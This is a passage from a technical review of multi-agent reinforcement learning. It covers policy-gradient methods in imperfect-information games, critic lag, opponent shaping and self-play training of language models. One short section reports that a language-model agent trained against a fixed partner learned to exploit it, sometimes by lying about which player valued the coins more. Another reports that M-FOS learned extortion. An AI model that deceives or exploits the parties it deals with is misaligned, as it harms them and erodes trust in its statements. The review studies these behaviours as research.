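Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO already does roughly what MMD does. PPO raises expected reward, usually includes an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update. They hypothesised that PPO and similar methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because they were poorly tuned, often with too little entropy. To test this, they needed games large enough to challenge neural networks but small enough that exact exploitability could be computed. They wrote software that computes it for five games, typically in under two minutes per policy.

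| Game | Information states, millions | First player's expected result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.55 |

Results range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In Liar's Dice, players see only their own dice and take turns raising a claim about all the dice. In the other games, players can't see where the opponent has moved. A player who tries to play in an occupied cell can choose again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

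The comparison covered NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD, a CFR-based deep learning method called ESCHER, and three general policy-gradient methods (PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient, or PPG). All seven used networks with three layers of 512 units. Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and game, multiplying most default values by a factor between one eighth and eight. They ran each setting three times for 10 million steps, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each algorithm and game with ten new random seeds, so that lucky tuning runs would not inflate the final results. This added 1,750 runs.

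PPO, MMD and PPG did about equally well and had the lowest exploitability overall. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO also did poorly, except for some runs in ordinary Dark Hex that found an exact equilibrium. That game is unusual because the first player has a winning strategy that needs no randomness, so it is a weak test of whether a method can learn to randomize its play. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

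The entropy coefficient made a large difference. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with values between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas seven widely used software libraries set PPO's default between 0 and 0.01. Srinivasan and colleagues had earlier found that 0.1 worked best in poker. These results support the view that earlier researchers often tested PPO with settings unsuited to these games.

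Rudolph and colleagues say the results support their hypothesis but don't establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one version each of the fictitious-play, double-oracle (PSRO) and CFR approaches, although dozens of variants exist. Other settings might have worked better, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. Training each new PSRO policy for up to 20 times as long within the same total budget generally made the results worse.

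PPO and MMD agree, but their results are also not fully independent, because the MMD code was the PPO code with one KL term added. All three policy-gradient methods started from an entropy coefficient that had already worked for MMD in such games, while many of NFSP's defaults came from Leduc poker, a much smaller game.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?*, found a similar pattern in a takeover-auction game, where a general policy-gradient method came very close to equilibrium but NFSP failed to converge. Play against people provides stronger evidence that policy gradients can work in large games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combined self-play with search during games. It beat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by a large margin. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026),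 in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play in a real-time strategy game and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest network. Both systems were very strong against people, but these results don't measure exploitability, so a specialised opponent might still find weaknesses.

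### What separate training phases can show

PPG alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase. Under the default settings in Rudolph and colleagues' study, the policy phase has 32 rounds, each with one pass of policy training and one of value training. The auxiliary phase then makes six more passes to train the value estimates, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its previous behaviour. PPO has no auxiliary phase and trains the policy and value estimates together.

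PPG's similar results suggest that its extra phase wasn't necessary for good performance at this scale. If updating actor and critic together were a major source of error in these games, PPG might have had a clear advantage. But PPG also updates its critic during the policy phase, so the comparison doesn't test complete separation of actor and critic updates. Neither method separates the players' updates, because one network plays both sides and any change to the policy also changes the opponent. The study also didn't measure the critics' tracking errors, which entropy bonuses and small policy steps might have kept low in both methods.

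An exact critic can still leave the actor with noisy updates. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, use matching pennies to show why. If the second player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, both of the first player's actions have an expected value of zero. PPO's usual advantage estimate, which adds up prediction errors over later moves, can still be +1 or −1 depending on which side the second player picks. In many single-agent tasks this noise fades as the policy becomes more certain, but in these games the equilibrium policies are random, so the noise can persist.

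VRPO uses a centralised critic of action values to average over the possible later actions. With an exact critic, this removes the noise from sampling those actions. Even an inaccurate critic leaves the average update unbiased if the games come from current policies and the estimate follows each game to its end without discounting later corrections. Under these conditions, stale values only add noise. VRPO reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of independent PPO, multi-agent PPO, MMD and PPG. The improvement suggests that noise in the actor's updates was an important limitation in these games, separate from any lag in the critic.

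### A proof that needs early decisions to move slowly

In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof of best-iterate convergence for a policy-gradient method in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their algorithm, QFR, samples complete games from the current policies and updates only the information states it visits. It avoids tracking error by using the observed result of each game instead of a learned critic. It also uses regularisation and one-step forecasts like those in Wei and colleagues' method.

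The theorem requires earlier decisions in a game to use smaller learning rates than later ones. This can help in the betting game because, if the first player changes its bluffing slowly, the odds that a bet is a bluff stay nearly constant while the second player learns how to respond. In the zero-sum Markov games discussed earlier, changes in later states disturbed the values of earlier ones. With hidden information, changes in earlier decisions can also disturb the values of later ones.

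Best-iterate convergence means that at least one policy pair from training comes close to equilibrium. After T iterations with suitable step sizes, the best pair's distance from the regularised equilibrium is at most of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The last pair may be worse, and finding the best one requires checking exploitability during training, which is impractical in very large games. The regularised equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium by an amount that depends on the regularisation strength.

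Liu and colleagues tested QFR on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small Liar's Dice game and 2 × 2 abrupt Dark Hex, with 100 runs per method. QFR did better than MMD in all four games. However, the experiments used the same learning rate for every decision, so they don't test whether slower learning for early decisions helps.

### Practising in a learned model

Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer aims to reduce the need for fresh data. It learns a model of the game from real play, then trains the actor and critic partly on games that the model generates. The model takes both players' actions as input, so the rules it has to learn stay the same when the opponent's policy changes. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs, this model learned the payoffs perfectly. A model given only one player's action became less accurate during training because it couldn't separate the game's rules from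 the opponent's behaviour.

In principle, current policies can play as many games in the model as the critic needs, which reduces the need for old data. Holeček and Lisý's main experiments still mixed real and generated games and corrected for data from other policies. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched ordinary R-NaD's final exploitability with about a quarter as many real interactions. In Leduc poker, the default version did worse than learning without a model because its model couldn't correctly distinguish the possible deals. Retuning brought performance close to that of R-NaD with a replay buffer, but the model still sometimes dealt two identical private cards.

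For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý trained PPO opponents to exploit the final policies. The table shows these opponents' total gain across both seats, averaged over ten runs, so lower is better. Goofspiel is a card game in which players bid for prizes.

| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
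| R-NaD with replay | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| NashDreamer with R-NaD | 0.17 | 1.17 |

The model helped R-NaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but by the end of training it made little difference to R-NaD in Battleship or MMD in Goofspiel. R-NaD's lead over MMD in Goofspiel shows that Rudolph and colleagues' ranking doesn't hold everywhere, although this study used the same MMD settings for every game. The figures are lower bounds, since a stronger opponent might find larger weaknesses. They were measured after equal amounts of real play, so they don't account for NashDreamer's additional training on generated games.

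## Social dilemmas: value estimates that ignore how others will learn

Unlike players in poker and other two-player zero-sum games, players in a social dilemma can gain by cooperating, but each earns more in the short run by acting selfishly. Learners in social dilemmas often settle on an outcome that is bad for everyone, even when their critics are accurate.

### Two ways to misjudge a partner

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 5.

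| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always earns 1 more in the current round. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, so a choice now can affect what the other player does later.

Suppose the second player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With γ = 0.9, cooperating lowers the first player's reward by 1 now and adds a discounted 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in the next round, a net gain of 3.5. If the second player then switches to always defecting, cooperating loses 1, but a stale critic still estimates a gain of 3.5. The critic corrects this error as it learns from new rounds, and a critic that learns faster corrects it sooner.

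Now suppose the second player cooperates 60% of the time regardless of what the first does. An exact critic estimates, correctly, that cooperating loses the first player 1. Always defecting would earn the first player 3 per round, while tit-for-tat would earn only 2.4. If both players learn from such estimates, both stop cooperating and earn nothing. But if the first player had kept to tit-for-tat, a second player that was still learning could have learned that cooperating gains 3.5, and both could have ended up earning 4 per round. The critic's estimate leaves this out because a value is defined as the expected return when every player keeps its current policy.

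In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) show this second failure without any critic error. They calculated exact values for an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two players that each followed the gradient of their own return averaged −1.98.

### Exploration when the critic is exact

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses actor-critic learners in the limit where the critic learns much faster than the actor. The tracking error is zero in this limit, so the theory does not include critic lag. The paper's matching pennies simulations used a critic step size of 0.01 and an actor step size of 10⁻⁷.

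With two actions, let z be the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first, and let D be how much more that action is worth under everyone's current policies. In suitable units of time, the actor follows

z′ = D − τz

where τ is the strength of an entropy bonus that encourages exploration. When τ is zero, z adds up all past value differences and forgets none of them. When τ is positive, old differences fade over a time of about 1/τ.

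The paper proves that, without exploration, learning preserves the suitably weighted volume of a set of nearby starting policies, even if the set stretches in one direction and shrinks in another. The set therefore can't collapse onto an equilibrium where every player still randomises in every state, so no such equilibrium attracts all nearby play. This extends the endless circling in matching pennies to games with any number of players and states. Policies can still settle where players always choose the same action.

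With exploration, an equilibrium is stable exactly when τ exceeds the fastest rate at which value differences amplify small deviations from it. In the chaotic two-state matching pennies game described earlier, play converged to even odds from all ten starting points tested when τ was 0.1.

The paper's second game adds an environment to the prisoner's dilemma in the table. The players start in a prosperous state with those payoffs. Any defection moves them to a degraded state, where both earn nothing and each step has a 5% chance of returning them to the prosperous state. With γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation makes the prosperous state worth 40 and the degraded state 12.4. A single defection against a cooperator yields 5 + 0.9 × 12.4 = 16.2 instead of 40. If the other player defects, however, the environment degrades anyway and cooperating only lowers a player's payoff by 1.

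Both outcomes are therefore stable without exploration. Players with equal starting policies learn to cooperate only if they begin by cooperating more than 48% of the time. Solving the equations for equal players gives these stable rates of cooperation in the prosperous state:

| Exploration strength τ | Stable cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% and 100% |
| 0.5 | 13% and nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
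| 3 | 52% and nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

The paper's plots, which include players with unequal starting policies, show the same pattern. At τ = 0.5, about half of all starting policies lead to cooperation. At τ = 1.5, all of them do, unless a player starts completely fixed on one action. Even stronger exploration undermines cooperation again.

Exploration helps here because it pulls policies towards 50% cooperation, which happens to be just above the 48% threshold. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 64%, and a stable equilibrium with less than 50% cooperation remains no matter how strong the exploration is.

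### When cooperation is stable

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, gives a simple stability test for policies that prescribe one action in each situation. A set of such policies is stable if every prescribed action is worth strictly more than any alternative, assuming everyone follows the policies afterwards. For actor-critic learners, the proof again assumes a fast critic. Each alternative action then loses probability at a rate proportional to how much less it is worth than the prescribed action.

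Win-stay, lose-shift is a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, two players who use it and keep cooperating each expect 40. If one defects, that player earns 5, both defect in the next round for nothing, and then cooperation resumes, for a total of 5 + 0.81 × 40 = 37.4. The strategy passes the test in general if

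γ > c / (b − c)

where b is the benefit of cooperation and c its cost. Here the threshold is 0.25. The test also suggests how much critic error cooperation can survive. At γ = 0.9 after mutual cooperation, an error has to favour defection by more than 2.6 to reverse the ranking.

Tit-for-tat fails the test because it prescribes defecting after a partner's defection, even though cooperating gains 3.5 against another tit-for-tat player. Ordinary learners therefore drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, which a partner can exploit.

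Applied to groups, the test shows that cooperation gets harder as the group grows. Geng and colleagues consider a public goods game in which players contribute to a pot that is multiplied and then shared equally. The multiplier is 2.8 in a prosperous state and 1.2 in a degraded one. Each defector raises the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. With γ = 0.999, cooperation in both states is stable only in groups of up to four.

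Permanent defection in the repeated game passes the same test, since cooperating with a player who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings no later gain. It is a bad outcome but not an instability, and making the critic more accurate doesn't remove it. In simulations, however, Q-learners that started by defecting reached win-stay, lose-shift, a change that Geng and colleagues attribute to noise from small batches of data.

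Good outcomes can also be unstable. In one experiment, actor-critic learners chose among 100 strategies that responded to the partner's last move. They moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version of it that cooperates after about a quarter of the partner's defections. They then cycled endlessly among three strategies, but cooperation stayed close to 100%.

### Learning with the partner's next update in view

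Opponent shaping tries to correct the second failure by taking the partner's learning into account. Foerster and co-workers introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA player assumes that its partner will take one ordinary gradient step, and improves its own return after that step:

Δφ₂ = β₂ ∇₂ V₂(φ₁, φ₂)
φ₁ ← φ₁ + β₁ ∇₁ V₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the players' policy parameters, β₁ and β₂ are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to φ₁ and φ₂. Since Δφ₂ depends on φ₁, the first player's gradient includes the effect of its policy on what the second player learns. A policy that reciprocates cooperation can now score well because it moves the second player's next update towards cooperating.

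LOLA needs access to the partner's rewards and learning rule, relies on noisy second derivatives, and accounts for only a few future updates. Lu and colleagues avoid these limits with M-FOS, which treats a whole training run as one long game. Each move in this larger game sets the shaping player's policy for one episode, after which the partner updates. M-FOS trains on the total return over 100 updates. The table shows average scores per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where "naive" means following the ordinary gradient.

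| First player v second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive v naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA v naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA v LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS v M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| M-FOS v LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS v naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |

LOLA and M-FOS each came close to mutual cooperation in self-play. But the ability that let M-FOS cooperate also let it exploit other learners. Against a naive player, it played tit-for-tat until the partner cooperated, then switched repeatedly between extortion and outright defection. The naive player's gradient steps were too slow to follow these switches, so it scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The version of M-FOS that beat LOLA was trained with a genetic algorithm. A version trained with PPO only drew, at about −1.03 each.

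Shaping can also fail when its assumption about the partner is wrong. In the game of Chicken, a player who drives straight while the other swerves gains 1, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. When two LOLA players met, each treated the other as a naive learner and drove straight to pressure it into swerving, and they averaged −85.96. M-FOS players avoided this and scored −0.01 against each other. Lu and colleagues trained them against naive learners at first and gradually shifted to self-play, because independent learning is unstable in such games.

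### Multiplying two advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a change in the actor's advantage. They assume that the partner tends to choose actions with high estimated values, following a softmax. The first agent can then influence the partner by changing those values. After some approximations, the modified advantage at step t is

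A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + wγ S(t) A₂(t)
S(t) = Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' ordinary advantages for the joint action, and w sets the strength of shaping. If the first agent has recently done better than expected, S(t) is positive and the extra term favours actions that help the partner. If S(t) is negative, the extra term favours actions that hurt the partner.

This example uses two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with γ = 0.9 and w = 1. Both players initially cooperate or defect with equal probability, so the average payoff is 2. The first player's advantage is 2 after mutual cooperation and −3 after cooperating with a defector. In the second round, the partner cooperates. If the first player also cooperates, its ordinary advantage is 2 and the partner's advantage is 2. If the first player defects, its ordinary advantage is 3 and the partner's advantage is −3. The table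 shows the modified advantages when the first player cooperated in round one.

| Partner's choice in round one | S in round two | Cooperate in round two | Defect in round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1.8 | 2 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 5.24 | 3 − 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = −1.86 |
| Defected | −2.7 | 2 − 0.9 × 2.7 × 2 = −2.86 | 3 + 0.9 × 2.7 × 3 = 10.29 |

Ordinary advantages favour defecting in both rows, while the modified ones favour copying the partner's last move, as tit-for-tat does. In a longer version of the game, agents trained with the modified advantages learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat.

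Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term leaves existing Nash equilibria in place, because every action played there has an advantage of zero. Permanent defection is one of these equilibria, so the method changes which outcome learning is likely to reach without removing the bad one. The proof doesn't fully cover equilibria in which agents choose randomly, because an action's advantage is then zero only on average over the partner's choices, while the formula uses the advantage of each joint action.

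### What the product asks of the critics

The method needs a value estimate for each agent, and therefore access to both agents' rewards during training. It is also more sensitive to stale baselines, which add only noise to an ordinary actor update. This still holds for the baseline inside A₂(t), because earlier rounds have already fixed S(t) when the first agent acts. But if errors in the first agent's past advantages shift S(t) by a constant e, the average update gains the term

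wγ e E[ A₂(t) ∇ log π₁ ]

This generally isn't zero, because the partner's advantage depends on what the first agent does. If the first agent's baseline in the example is 4 too low in round one, its advantage after the partner's defection appears to be +1 instead of −3, and S becomes 0.9. The modified advantages in round two become 3.62 for cooperating and 0.57 for defecting, so the agent learns to reward a defector.

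Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, argue that this bias can help keep agents out of mutual defection early in training. While policies improve, a lagging critic underestimates returns, so S is positive on average and the update favours joint gains. The bias fades as the critic catches up. The argument depends on returns rising, however. If the agents are already drifting towards defection and their returns are falling, a lagging critic overestimates those returns and the bias works against the partner.

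They suggest that this bias partly explains results in InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. They multiplied the effect of spending on climate mitigation by 70 to make the game a clear social dilemma. With five companies and three investors, Advantage Alignment agents finished with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with rewards for sustainable investment. They used self-play for Advantage Alignment but not for PPO, because each method did better that way.

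### Dividing goods and sharing apples

In the 2024 work's negotiation game, two agents each claim between 0 and 5 units of every item. If their claims total more than 5, they split the item in proportion to their claims. When an item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, they earn a combined reward of 3 if both claim the maximum, and 5 if the agent who values it less leaves all of it to the other.

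PPO agents claimed the maximum for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation. Their training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues used the policy with the best return from each run instead of the final one. The result shows that the method can find such policies, but it doesn't show that agents keep them as training continues.

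Commons Harvest is a larger test in which seven agents gather apples from six bushes. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and not at all when none do. Each agent sees only an image of its surroundings. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a specially trained exploiter gets 1. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, and no baseline averaged more than 0.94.

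The weight w changed what the agents learned. At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents. At 1, agents guarded individual bushes and drove others away, which gave the best evaluation score. At 2, they moved around and left some apples on every bush. This earned the group the most when everyone did it, but greedy agents could exploit it.

### Language models that learn to be greedy

Language models have already learned habits of cooperation from human text, which might protect them from mutual defection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this with several small open models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Their ordinary training method, multi-agent GRPO, uses the average return of comparable games as its baseline instead of a learned critic, so a slow critic can't explain its results.

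They used three games, each with ten rounds. The first was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The second was a text version of the negotiation game. In the third, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player sees only its own half of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they have to exchange messages.

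Ordinary training made every model greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to describe their private information honestly but still claim all the coins. With Advantage Alignment, Qwen2.5 7B usually learned to cooperate. The table shows average rewards per round over three runs when parts of the method are removed.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Negotiation | Trust-and-Split |
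|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No past versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouped baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Both players greedy, for comparison | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The shaping term was necessary in every game, but in two of them it wasn't enough by itself. Without past versions as opponents, agents became greedy in the negotiation game. In Trust-and-Split, learning stalled without the grouped baseline, which reduces noise by comparing games with the same random conditions. If the shaping weight was too large, agents could increase the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

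About two of the method's eight runs with Qwen ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text. Piche and colleagues attribute the Qwen failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which is another source of instability, unrelated to a stale critic.

The trained agents also took some advantage of generous partners. In Trust-and-Split they earned 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1. Against greedy agents they earned slightly less than their opponents (26.2 versus 30.0), while unconditional cooperators earned far less than theirs (17.5 versus 50.6).

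Piche and colleagues then trained new agents with the ordinary method against fixed partners. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the same training led to cooperation without a shaping term, because the partner's current policy already retaliated against greed and so made cooperation the better choice.

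## Language models trained by self-play

Piche and colleagues trained their negotiating language models without a learned critic, and most reinforcement learning on language models now omits it too. One reason is memory use. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that in PPO-style training the critic is typically a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) adds that such critics are often unstable to train.

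### Group averages in place of a critic

The usual replacement is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt N times, and GRPO scores each answer against the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the rewarded answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

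GRPO avoids the most harmful kind of stale value, a stale estimate inside a bootstrapped target, because it uses the reward that the answer earned. The group mean also comes from the same batch as the answers, so it reflects the policies that just played.

However, the other agents still change between batches, and players can cycle around an equilibrium even when their value estimates are exact. Dropping the critic also makes it harder to work out which turns of a long game mattered.

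### One running average per role

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The prompt told the model which side it was on, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each move. A win earned 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The two sides can have different prospects, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline for each role p in each game, which it calls role-conditioned advantage estimation:

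b_p ← α b_p + (1 − α) R_p
A_p = R_p − b_p

Here α is a decay factor, set to 0.95. The baseline already includes the current result when the advantage is computed. Substituting the first line into the second gives A_p = α(R_p − old b_p), so this introduces no bias beyond shrinking every advantage by 5%. Including an answer's own reward in a group mean is harmless for the same reason, since it only multiplies advantages by (N − 1)/N.

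Without the baselines, training broke down within about 200 steps. The model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. The gradients spiked erratically and then nearly vanished. With the baselines, the gradients stayed stable and responses settled at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters. In the full experiments, self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games raised it to 39.7%.

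### How far the average lags

A running average gives the result from j games ago a weight of (1 − α)αʲ, so the average age of its contents is

α / (1 − α)

The baseline's lag is 1 game for α = 0.5, 19 games for 0.95 and 99 for 0.99. SPIRAL collects 128 samples per policy update. If each sample is a whole game, a lag of 19 games is about 0.15 updates. If each sample is a single turn and games last eight turns, the same lag is a little over one update. Either way, the baseline is nearly current, and the remaining lag adds only noise on average.

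### Does a pooled baseline bias the gradient?

In the plain policy gradient, a baseline that doesn't depend on the action contributes zero on average, so it doesn't bias the gradient. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) proves this for several language models acting together. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) justifies separate baselines by saying that a single baseline for both roles biases the gradient, which is wrong for the plain policy gradient.

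A pooled baseline adds noise. In a zero-sum game the two players' results always sum to zero, so the pooled average is zero and pooling is the same as having no baseline. SPIRAL's ablation therefore also tests pooling. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest, its average result is 0.6. Its mean squared advantage is then 0.64 with its own baseline and 1 with a pooled one. If it wins 95% of games, the figures are 0.19 and 1.

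Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, describe the problem more accurately, as one of gradient size. They study teams of language models with different jobs, such as searching and answering. If agent k's rewards have mean μₖ and variance σₖ², while the whole group's have μ and σ², pooled normalisation multiplies the agent's average squared gradient by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Gradients provably explode if this factor grows without limit. In a fixed group of N answers, it can't exceed N − 1, because no result can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean. A sevenfold increase, the maximum for a group of eight, could still be disruptive. Giving each agent its own mean and standard deviation largely eliminated the spikes, and average accuracy rose by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on multi-turn search compared with ordinary GRPO.

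The zero-bias identity covers only the plain gradient, and practical training departs from it in several ways.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can change the direction of the update when the group is small. Suppose one answer always earns 1, while another earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. In a group of two, normalisation gives the higher reward +1 and the lower reward −1, however large the difference. When the group contains one of each answer, the safe answer has the higher reward 80% of the time, so training makes it more likely even though its average reward is half as large. In a large group, the standard deviation varies little between groups, and the update favours the answer with the higher average.

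Clipping matters once the model trains on the same batch more than once. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, the clipping range is 0.2, and a first pass has raised one action's probability by 25% and lowered the other's by 25%. With a correct baseline, both advantages are zero and there is no further update. If the baseline is too low, both advantages are positive, but clipping blocks the update for the action whose probability rose, so training only raises the other action's probability. If the baseline is too high, both advantages are negative, and clipping blocks the update for the action whose probability fell, so training only lowers the other's. In both cases, the policy moves back towards its old probabilities.

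GRPO also commonly divides each answer's update by the answer's length L. If all answers earn r and the baseline is b, the average update becomes

(r − b) ∇E[1/L]

A baseline that is too low then favours short answers, and one that is too high favours long ones. If the roles shared one baseline, the role that usually wins would learn to write less, and the role that usually loses would learn to write more.

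SPIRAL omits the length division, so the division can't explain why its reasoning collapsed. It made two passes over each batch with clipping, and it capped the size of the gradient, which gives noisy batches less weight. Either practice could have turned noise from the missing baselines into bias, but the ablation doesn't separate their effects.

### MARSHAL: credit for each turn

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended self-play to a cooperative game. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of a card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own. They then tested it on Connect Four, Leduc poker and Simple Hanabi, which are related but harder games.

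MARSHAL credits each turn only with the rewards that follow it, and subtracts the average of these sums for the same role:

A_k = (r_k + r_{k+1} + … + r_K) − mean for that role

An earlier form of GRPO normalises each turn's reward before adding up the results, so it subtracts the mean once for every remaining turn. If the mean reward per turn is 0.5, a move that leads to a total reward of 2 over two turns scores 2 − 1 = 1 before division by the standard deviation, while a move that leads to the same total over six turns scores 2 − 3 = −1. Normalising before summing introduces bias because the baseline depends on how long the game lasts, which the move can affect.

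The table shows the results when Yuan and colleagues removed each change. Scores run from 0, the worst observed result, to 100, the best possible one. Paired scores are for moving first and moving second, in that order.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full method | No role-specific baseline | No turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 82.7 / 31.2 | 74.6 / 24.2 |
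| Tic-tac-toe | Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 75.4 / 19.6 | 92.5 / 21.0 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | 63.9 / 62.1 | 35.7 / 21.5 | 32.3 / 31.2 |
| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | 33.9 | 32.1 | 30.7 |

The changes improved transfer to new games more than performance on the training games, where removing one of them sometimes raised the score. Separate baselines made little difference to the Hanabi agent. This would be expected if they help by reducing noise, because the agent's two roles earn similar returns.

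Training on the same three games with SPIRAL's estimator gave a score of 24.9 instead of 54.3 in Mini Hanabi and 6.1 instead of 54.6 in Leduc poker, but a slightly better score in Kuhn poker. SPIRAL's estimator assigns the result of the whole game to every turn, which suits Hanabi poorly because each successfully played card earns a point during the game.

Self-play also avoided a failure that appeared with fixed opponents. An agent trained only against an equilibrium Kuhn poker player still played Kuhn poker reasonably well, but it lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and scored zero in Hanabi. Results that uniform look more like broken output than bad strategy. Agents also lost games by writing overlong responses. When Yuan and colleagues removed a penalty on long responses from tic-tac-toe training, the share of Mini Hanabi games lost this way rose from 9.6% to 20.4%.

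### When every game ends the same way

Wang and colleagues used games with freer conversation. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Negotiation, players trade five resources that they value differently, and in Two Dollar, they split a sum of money under secret instructions. With existing self-play methods, rewards in Negotiation rose during training while the win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. Nearly all games eventually ended the same way, so the baseline matched the result and the advantages vanished.

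This happens with a perfectly accurate baseline. Removing the baseline wouldn't help, because the average gradient is zero when every action leads to the same result.

Their method, DEPT, keeps a fast running average (α = 0.5) and a slow one (α = 0.95) for each role. It measures stagnation by how close the two are, and combines this with H, the entropy of the results, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

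λ = [ 1 − tanh |b_fast − b_slow| ] √(1 − H)

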